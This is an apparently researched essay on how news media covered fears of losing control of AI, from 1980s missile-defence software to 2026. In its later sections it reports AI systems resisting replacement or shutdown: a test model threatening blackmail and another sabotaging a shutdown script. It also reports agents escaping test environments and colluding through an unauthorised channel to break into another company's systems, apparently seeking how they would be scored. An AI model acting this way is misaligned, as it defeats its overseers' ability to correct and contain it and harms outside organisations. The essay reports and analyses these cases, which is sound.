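Parnas set out his reasons in a series of short essays. The programmers would have to write software to recognise and track weapons whose behaviour they could not know in advance. Large programs become reliable only after people have used them and corrected their errors, but nobody could test this one realistically without a nuclear war. A real battle would be over before anyone could fix a fault. He concluded that the government could never have good reason to trust the system. He did not expect AI to solve these problems, because programs based on rules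 of thumb would be even harder to predict.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded in California in the early 1980s by computer scientists worried about nuclear war, helped publicise the dispute. In October 1985 it co-sponsored a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI, argued against Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, who thought the software was possible. Cohen chaired an official panel that reported in December. The panel agreed that a tightly centralised system would be too complex, but recommended dividing the work among stations that could fight almost independently, so that a fault in one would be less likely to disable the rest.

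Parnas was mainly worried that the defence would fail when needed, which is a different problem from a machine that people cannot stop. The two are connected, though, because if events move too fast for people to intervene, they cannot correct the system when it ignores a real attack or responds to a false one.

### The 1987 crash and the Morris worm

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many reports blamed "program trading", in which computers placed large batches of orders. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy that required investors to sell as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more sales. The presidential commission that investigated the crash described "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by these investors. The crash was only partly a case of machines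 out of control, because fund managers had chosen the rules and could have abandoned them. But it shows how instructions that look harmless can combine to produce an outcome that no single firm intended or could stop.

The Morris worm was closer to a real loss of control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had tried to limit how often it would infect the same machine, but he misjudged the rate. So many copies accumulated that thousands of computers slowed or stopped, and he could not call the program back. The New York Times first reported a "virus" in military computers. Its next headline was about Morris, whose father was a computer security expert at the National Security Agency. After that, the press largely covered the worm as a story about a young man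 and a crime, much as it had covered the 414s.

### Predictions of superhuman machines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end soon afterwards. He argued that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a still better machine, so progress would accelerate to a point, which he called the singularity, where people could no longer foresee or direct it.

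Vinge also argued that keeping such a machine locked up might fail, because if it thought millions of times faster than its owners, it would have time to devise helpful-sounding advice that would eventually free it. He thought bans would not work either, because the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that someone else would go ahead. Whole Earth Review, a magazine with roots in the 1960s counterculture, published a version of the essay later that year.

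A very different warning reached a much larger readership in September 1995, when the Washington Post printed the 35,000-word manifesto of the "Unabomber". His bombs had killed three people, and he had promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. The Post shared the cost with the New York Times and published the manifesto on the advice of the attorney general and the FBI, so its publication does not show that editors had become more interested in the risks of AI.

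A few paragraphs of the manifesto deal with intelligent machines. The author, later identified as the former mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This is a passive loss of control, since he did not expect machines to seize power or people to hand it over deliberately. Kaczynski also described an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and uses them to dominate everyone else, which would be misuse rather than loss of control.

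### Deep Blue

Newsweek's cover line for Garry Kasparov's May 1997 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was "The Brain's Last Stand". In a New York Times article quoted by Fast and Horvitz, pundits called the match a milestone in the "inexorable advance" of AI. Kasparov told reporters that, as a human being, he was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding. He also suspected that people had secretly helped the computer, which IBM denied.

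Nobody lost control of Deep Blue. It could only play chess, IBM's engineers adjusted it between games, and the company retired it after the match. The coverage did encourage readers to think of machine intelligence as a contest that humanity might lose. But the word "inexorable" referred to the progress of the technology, and losing to a machine is different from being unable to switch it off.

### Bill Joy's essay and the replies

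In April 2000, Wired magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules). He argued that all three could produce organisms or machines that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, these could multiply beyond anyone's ability to contain them.

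Joy's argument about robots depended on computing power. He expected computers in 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for human-level intelligence. Robots that could also build copies of themselves might then compete with people for resources and win. He quoted Kaczynski's passage on dependence at length. He had first read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, before noticing who wrote it. Joy condemned Kaczynski's bombings, one of which had seriously injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, but could not dismiss his reasoning.

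Much of the essay concerned misuse. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, so that a small group or even one person could use them to cause mass destruction. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant choosing to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

The Washington Post reported the essay under the headline "From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction". The New York Times called it a warning to technologists "From One of Their Own". Vinge had made a similar prediction about machines seven years earlier, so the headlines suggest that the essay was news in large part because of who wrote it.

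John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had considered technology in isolation from society. They noted that public protest had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food and that working nanotechnology was still remote. They thought robots had made little progress towards real independence, partly because robots could not learn from others as humans do. Their argument is strongest for technologies that spread slowly and visibly, and weaker for an accident with something that copies itself, which could do its damage before society could react.

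Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real but rejected broad relinquishment. He argued that the technologies would come from thousands of small, useful advances, and that a ban would drive research underground and leave responsible scientists less able to build defences. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that faster machines would produce superhuman minds, because large programs remained fragile and difficult to write even as hardware improved rapidly. Parnas had treated unreliable software as a reason for alarm fifteen years earlier, whereas Lanier saw it as a reason to doubt that machines would take over. Both could be right, because a system far too unintelligent to displace people can still be dangerous when they rely on it too much.

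### Did the fear move from weapons to intelligence?

The idea that concern shifted from weapons and other systems to superhuman intelligence fits the famous warnings better than the news coverage. The reports of the 1980s described events and quoted military spokesmen, safety officials and lawyers. Vinge and Joy made predictions, and the press covered Joy's essay because he was a prominent technologist. The shift was therefore partly from news reports to opinion, and the two tend to focus on different kinds of danger.

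Both periods also have exceptions. In 1984, *The Terminator* showed a machine that had both control of weapons and superior intelligence. Around the same time, Japanese experts predicted that industrial robots would be at least 100 times more intelligent by 1990, and a government spokesman advised people to stay friendly with the robots.

Worries about ordinary systems outlasted the 1980s. In 1999 newspapers warned that computers might fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, Russian and American officers spent that New Year's Eve together in Colorado, watching for false missile warnings. In October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during a South African army exercise. Wired called it a "robot cannon", and an army spokesman said it had apparently jammed and then fired uncontrollably.

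## How did the theme enter mainstream news between 2009 and 2022?

Between 2009 and 2022, as coverage of AI grew, fear of losing control of AI became a familiar news subject, mainly because famous people voiced it. Most of the stories were about machines that did not yet exist, so readers depended on journalists to summarise the warnings fairly. Journalists usually quoted speakers accurately, but headlines often left out the speakers' conditions and doubts.

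### The Asilomar meeting

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, who later co-wrote the study of thirty years of New York Times coverage, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society for AI researchers. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. One group considered the pace of research and fears about control, another nearer-term problems such as privacy and crime, and a third ethics and law.

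Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. They recommended research on checking how complex systems behave, and passed on a suggestion that scientists do more to explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely.

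Their interim report came out in August, after the press had covered the meeting. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) ran on the front page in late July and drew on interviews with attendees. It opened with "impressed and alarmed" scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The caption on a photograph of a robot that could recharge itself read, "Servant now, master later?" A few paragraphs later, the article reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence and had paid particular attention to misuse of AI by criminals.

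The headline had some basis, because the panel's members disagreed with each other. One of them, David McAllester, discussed the article with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who thought it read a bit like bad science fiction. In *The Singularity* (2009), Fortnow reported McAllester's view that computers would definitely out-think people eventually, possibly within a couple of decades. But the headline alone gave the wrong impression of the majority opinion. According to slides by the panel's co-chair, Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, the general feeling in 2009 was that warnings came from outside the field and were too alarmist.

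The story became more dramatic as other publications picked it up. Campbell's *Smart machines* (2009), in New Scientist, began with an invasion led by intelligent machines. Arlidge's *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (2009), published by Times Online in London, turned a meeting held "in private" into a "secret meeting". The New York Times had reported that computer worms and viruses, which are hard to eradicate, could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of intelligence. Arlidge wrote in his opening paragraphs that the systems that wage war and answer telephones had become as indestructible as cockroaches. He also wrote that the scientists feared scenarios from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* could come true, although he reported in the same article that they dismissed the singularity as fanciful.

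### Two books

James Barrat, a documentary maker, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in October 2013. The title echoes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat's subtitle gave the phrase a darker meaning by linking the invention to the end of the human era.

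Barrat argued that any sufficiently complex system with goals would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing for the New Yorker's website, objected that existing AI had no such drives, but he accepted that machines' goals might change as they became smarter. His article had a restrained headline, "Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence". Real Clear Technology added the line "How the Human Race Goes and Gets Itself Killed" to the book's title.

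*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, made a similar central argument to Barrat's book but reached more readers and became a New York Times best-seller. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to win a game. Such a machine might still prevent people from switching it off, even without hating them. Bostrom presented this as a danger to prepare for, gave few concrete predictions, and warned readers that many of the book's points were "probably wrong".

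Khatchadourian found that the argument about AI's dangers had taken place largely on blogs and in the popular press, which caricatured both sides. Headlines ranged from the question of whether super-intelligent machines would kill everyone to the assurance that AI would not end the human race. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

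### Hawking and Musk

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote an article for the Independent. They discussed autonomous weapons and economic disruption before turning to machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

The headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* named only Hawking and *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. It left out his three co-authors, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, who was the only one of the four working in the field. In *Transcendence trailer* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guessed that Tegmark had initiated and drafted the article, because it closely resembled something Tegmark had written earlier. The newspaper was not solely to blame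 for the film reference, because the article also opens with it.

Hawking's best-known warning came that December, when the BBC asked him about new software that helped him communicate. He replied that the primitive AI already in existence had been very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, kept "could" but dropped the distinction between existing and full AI. The story covered both and included a more hopeful view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) then compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films, in which Skynet sets out to exterminate people,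 although Hawking had described people being outcompeted.

Musk made his most quoted remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, when an audience member asked him about AI. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he replied that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was "probably that". He said he was increasingly inclined to support some regulatory oversight, then compared AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon and is sure he can control it.

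Musk's comparison is about the overconfidence of a man summoning a demon, but the headline of Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) left out the man. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* turned Musk's guess about the threat from AI into a ranking against two crises then in the news. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* likened Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor in the *Iron Man* films. Musk himself had already said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he had in mind.

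Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined them in January 2015. University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) gives his answer at length. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which should be positive if people managed it well. He thought superintelligence would become a concern a few decades later, and could not understand why some people were not concerned. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) picked out that last remark.

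In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015), Markoff summarised the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates as being about "self-aware machines out to do harm". Neither Hawking nor Gates had mentioned self-awareness or malice in the remarks that made news. Russell tried to correct this misunderstanding in *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (The New York Times, 2015). He explained that the danger does not depend on consciousness, because a program can pursue a goal without any of the background values that people take for granted.

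### The 2015 open letter

In early January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute then published a mild open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions "potential pitfalls" and recommends research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It contains no request to halt research or reference to human extinction.

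The headlines were much less mild. The technology site CNET ran Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), which began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave humanity, but added that this was decades away. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* named Hawking and Musk before any of the AI researchers who had signed.

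Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused many journalists of lying. It quoted Bart Selman, who had helped write the institute's letter, as saying that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that achieve the goals people set for them in unexpected ways. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

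The criticism was largely fair, but it understated the letter's concern with control. A research document accompanying the letter discussed superintelligence, and making systems do what people want is a problem of control even if nobody expects a takeover. Musk soon promised $10 million for research through the institute, explaining that civilisation might not recover from some possible outcomes. Popular Science then added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

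More than 8,000 people eventually signed, but it is hard to tell from a signature what the signer feared. The signers included both Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

In July 2015 researchers published a separate letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles about it and notes that much of the attention again went to famous signatories such as Musk and Hawking. These articles are not necessarily about loss of control, since armies would deploy the weapons deliberately.

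### How a technical worry became a news story

By early 2015, many of these stories followed the same pattern. A famous person, usually from outside AI research, gave a short, frightening quote. The journalist compared it to a film, and an AI researcher replied that there was no need to panic.

Famous speakers and films made the theme easier to report. Hawking's or Musk's fame made their remarks newsworthy, so nobody had to judge whether Bostrom's argument was sound. Popular Science complained that their quotations had become a "goldmine" for busy editors, who could reuse them without interviewing anyone. Films helped readers picture a machine that did not exist, but they also tended to replace the original worry, that a machine would pursue the wrong goal too effectively, with the worry that it would hate people.

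Researchers' rebuttals added balance and often gave news outlets a second story. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* printed researchers' answers in full, but its headline still used Gates's name to attract readers. Markoff's reassuring article about a rescue robot competition still had the Terminator in its headline. Such articles probably made the theme more familiar even as they argued against it.

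This pattern is drawn from well-known cases, and warnings that attracted little coverage may have had the same features. Bostrom's book also appeared when AI was visibly improving. Selman's slides describe a change of mood among researchers in the five years after Asilomar and attribute it mainly to computers finally starting to recognise images and speech. Without that progress, the same quotations might have seemed much less newsworthy.

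### What the sceptics argued

The most common objection was that superintelligence was too far away to worry about. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's pioneers, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Etzioni accepted that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions Bostrom raised, but thought no responsible person expected anything like true AI within five to ten years. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and asked for evidence.

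Selman had a more technical reason to doubt that more computing power would make a system explosively more capable, as believers in an intelligence explosion tended to assume. He argued that the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially, so even huge resources may produce only modest gains, and something possible in principle can still be impossible in practice.

Others questioned the motives behind the warnings. Jaron Lanier, who had also disagreed with Bill Joy in 2000, thought the debate was about religion, with superintelligence as the end of days. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared Musk's fears to exaggerated predictions about the year-2000 computer bug, and called it hypocritical to warn about AI while building self-driving cars. According to NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (2018), Musk replied that Pinker had confused software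 for a single task, such as driving, with general AI. This reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers the comparison with the year-2000 bug.

Many researchers also thought that attention to extinction distracted from problems such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. Bostrom feared the opposite, that these concerns would "swallow up" the longer-term ones.

Stuart Russell used a story from nuclear physics to answer the argument that advanced AI was too far off to worry about. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's confidence is weak evidence that a breakthrough is far off, though it doesn't show that one in AI was close. AI researchers had made similar mistakes. In October 2014 Tomaso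 Poggio of MIT predicted that describing the content of images would require at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, although Poggio denied that it understood them.

Headlines that contrasted frightened celebrities with calm experts oversimplified the dispute. McAllester told Khatchadourian that it would feel like hubris to be 99% certain of safety for the next fifty years. Reporters could have accurately quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who would sign one of the 2023 letters on AI risk, on either side. He did not expect true AI before 2070, but he also pointed out that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

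### The Facebook chatbots that "invented a language"

In 2017 a story about loss of control spread around the world without a warning from anyone famous. That June, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of chatbots that negotiate in English. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each player, and neither could see the other's values, so they had to negotiate.

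The researchers first trained a chatbot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then made it practise against another copy of itself, rewarding it for better deals but not for proper English. When both copies could change during practice, their messages drifted into repetitive nonsense, such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me".

The team wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, so this was useless to them. They kept one copy fixed as a stand-in for a human partner and let only the other one learn. Facebook described this change in a blog post when the study came out. The researchers could alter or stop the programs at any time, so the episode was not a loss of control.

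In mid-July the magazine Fast Company asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages that humans cannot understand. The article included the researchers' explanation that they had not rewarded the chatbots for sticking to English. By the end of the month, the Independent and the Telegraph were reporting that Facebook had shut down "robots" after they began talking in their own language. The "robots" were programs that exchanged text about imaginary hats, and the reported shutdown was a routine adjustment. The Sun quoted a robotics professor who thought similar behaviour could be lethal in military robots.

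The timing probably helped the chatbot story spread. Musk had just told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and had then argued publicly with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about whether such warnings were irresponsible. The chatbots, built in Facebook's laboratory, seemed to prove Musk right.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He explained that programs were already known to invent their own codes, and that if changing an experiment's settings meant "shutting down AI", researchers did so all the time. Gizmodo, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes published corrections within days, but the false version kept circulating, and USA Today was still debunking it in 2021. The experiment did illustrate a real concern, that people would find it harder to supervise programs whose messages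 they could not read, but it did not show that anyone had failed to stop a machine.

### LaMDA and the question of machine minds

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed that LaMDA, Google's language model for conversation, had become sentient, meaning it could have feelings. Lemoine had been testing whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. In conversations he published, LaMDA produced statements that it was a person and had a deep fear of being turned off. The Guardian compared that exchange to HAL's resistance to being switched off in *2001*.

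Google replied that its specialists had reviewed Lemoine's evidence and found it did not support the claim. Many outside researchers agreed. A language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, including science fiction and people's descriptions of their fears, so it can produce a moving account of an inner life without having one. Lemoine had also asked leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. The linguist Emily Bender told the Post that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-generated words.

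The dispute was mainly about whether LaMDA had a mind and, if so, how people should treat it. Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he helped arrange for it to speak to a lawyer. He did not claim that Google could not direct or stop it. Whether a machine has feelings is a separate question from whether people can control it. LaMDA had only produced sentences about being shut down and had done nothing to prevent it.

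Coverage of LaMDA is hard to classify as being about loss of control. An article about whether it had feelings does not fit the definition, but one that used the HAL comparison to suggest that such systems might resist their operators could. Google dismissed Lemoine in July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and millions of people could soon have similar conversations.

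## How did the theme become a leading news story between 2023 and 2026?

Fear of losing control of AI became prominent twice in these years. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, most of the coverage reported warnings from well-known people. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and by mid-September the subject was leading the evening news on American television.

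### 2023: warnings from inside the field

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited number of people try a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours, and the newspaper published the transcript. The chatbot, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney, produced messages that expressed a wish to be free and alive, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had steered it towards such subjects by asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the parts of their personality that people hide. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the software, and within days it limited each chat to five questions.

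Microsoft could correct its product, so this was at most a mild and brief loss of control. But unlike LaMDA the year before, the Bing chatbot was available to people outside the company. Several posted their own hostile exchanges with it, so journalists no longer had to rely on one employee's account.

Coverage of AI at the most visited free English-language news sites rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and articles increasingly linked AI with danger. Television stations began to run stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The business channel CNBC ran the most, which suggests that many of these stories were about companies and products.

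On 22 March the Future of Life Institute followed its mild open letter of 2015 with a much stronger one. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. The 2015 letter had not mentioned a machine takeover, although journalists had read one into it. The signatories of the new letter included Elon Musk, whose name began many of the headlines, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. A few early signatures, including one from "Xi Jinping", were fake.

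A week later TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI risk for about twenty years. He thought a six-month pause was far too short, because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth. A Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about this prediction, and the question drew laughter.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was harder to dismiss. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left the company and no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were decades away. The headline called him "The Godfather of A.I." and included the words "danger ahead". Many of the dangers he described were more immediate, such as fake images and misuse by "bad actors". Hinton said on Twitter that he had left not to criticise Google, but so that he could talk about AI without considering the effect on the company.

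On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times and the Washington Post put extinction in their headlines and attributed the warning to industry or technology leaders, although more than 100 professors of AI had also signed.

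The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. It would cover a machine escaping human control, but also misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with AI's help. Articles about the statement were therefore about existential risk, but only some were about loss of control.

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI might lead to catastrophic harm, either deliberate or from unintended problems of control. The summit gave political reporters a reason to cover the subject. Still, many headlines about the prime minister's conversation with Musk as the summit ended focused on Musk's prediction that eventually nobody would need a job.

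Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some reports described the dispute as one between caution and speed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an analysis for Fortune, argues that much of the public saw the episode as an internal company matter.

### Did attention fall in 2024?

Television coverage of loss of control had probably faded by April 2024, but the evidence is indirect. That month the GDELT Project, which monitors world news by computer, published a graph of television coverage. Its *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that the company had largely disappeared from television news even though it still led the industry. Mentions of OpenAI are a poor measure of the theme, because most stories that mention the company have nothing to do with loss of control, and a story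 about loss of control need not mention the company. But if television news rarely mentioned the best-known AI company, it is unlikely to have spent much time on what that company's future products might do.

Warnings continued throughout 2024. In May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked with him on controlling future superhuman systems, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. In October Hinton won a Nobel Prize in physics and used the attention to repeat his concerns. Each event made news, but partly for other reasons, such as OpenAI's internal quarrels or the fate of a state law.

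Governments changed their emphasis too. A follow-up to the Bletchley summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice-President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### 2025: staged misbehaviour, a book and a proposed ban

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers had placed the model in a fictional company and given it emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to expose the affair. The word "blackmail" appeared in headlines around the world. That month Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, also reported that an OpenAI model had sometimes sabotaged a script meant to switch it off.

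Researchers had designed both situations to see what the models would do, so nobody had lost control of anything. In Anthropic's test, they had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. But the results gave journalists material they had lacked in 2023. They could now describe what an existing machine had done instead of reporting a famous person's opinion about future ones. The more careful articles explained that the engineer and the affair were invented.

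Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They argued that developers train a modern AI system until it performs well rather than writing its goals line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals it has acquired. A superhuman system with slightly wrong goals would, in their view, end up killing everyone. The book's title put this conditional prediction in a form short enough for a headline. The book became a New York Times best-seller, as Nick Bostrom's had in 2014, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it.

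In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised President Obama. The Associated Press headline named Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, who also signed. Famous names had featured in 2015 too, but the range of political views among the signatories was new.

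These events brought the theme back into the news, but not as the top story. *Perceptions of AI*, a report by the media-monitoring company CARMA, found that productivity and business were still the dominant themes in AI coverage in the first half of 2026, though questions about trust and who should control the technology were becoming more common.

Television had also begun to treat warnings from AI companies as news before any AI system had escaped. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, ABC's Good Morning America ran a segment titled *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's CEO raises concerns over rapidly developing AI technology* (2026) covers the network's June interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for regulation.

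### The summer of 2026

The main change came in July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Within about a week, Anthropic admitted that its models had also left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

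A second company's admission made the first harder to dismiss as one laboratory's carelessness. The news also came from the companies themselves. OpenAI agreed that its models had done it, so reporters did not have to weigh an insider's claim against a denial, as they had with LaMDA.

On 28 July employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reported signature counts ranged from 1,100 to more than 1,300, probably because people continued to sign. The signatories asked the US government to support the development of tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. CBS News' *AI workers at major companies call for slowdown of the technology's development* summarised this as a request for the government to slow AI down, but the signatories had asked only for support for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

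In August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how OpenAI would score their test.

METR's findings changed how people described the event. Lichtenberg's article refers to two escaped models, while by September others were talking about hundreds of agents, or a "swarm". These descriptions can both be true, since a company can run many copies of one model at once. But "swarm" sounds much more frightening, and it draws attention to the fact that the copies had coordinated without permission.

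By early September the companies' limited understanding of their own products had become a news story. A September 4 newsletter from Axios (2026) led with a report that AI's creators admit they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press.

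Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), this support set the case apart from earlier resignations in which researchers had given similar warnings.

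Hubinger's figure was not new either. Nolan pointed out that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The answer rose to 10% when the question specified that people losing control would be the cause. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, and the gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on the question's wording. The figure had been available for four years before it became headline news, when a named employee of a leading company endorsed it in public.

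PBS News Hour opened its programme the following evening with a seven-minute segment on the story, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The presenter, Geoff Bennett, asked Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed Coxon, why this warning had attracted so much more attention than others. Ramkumar answered that Coxon was giving up his career in the industry, that his claims were severe, and that they came after several incidents in which AI systems had hacked other companies.

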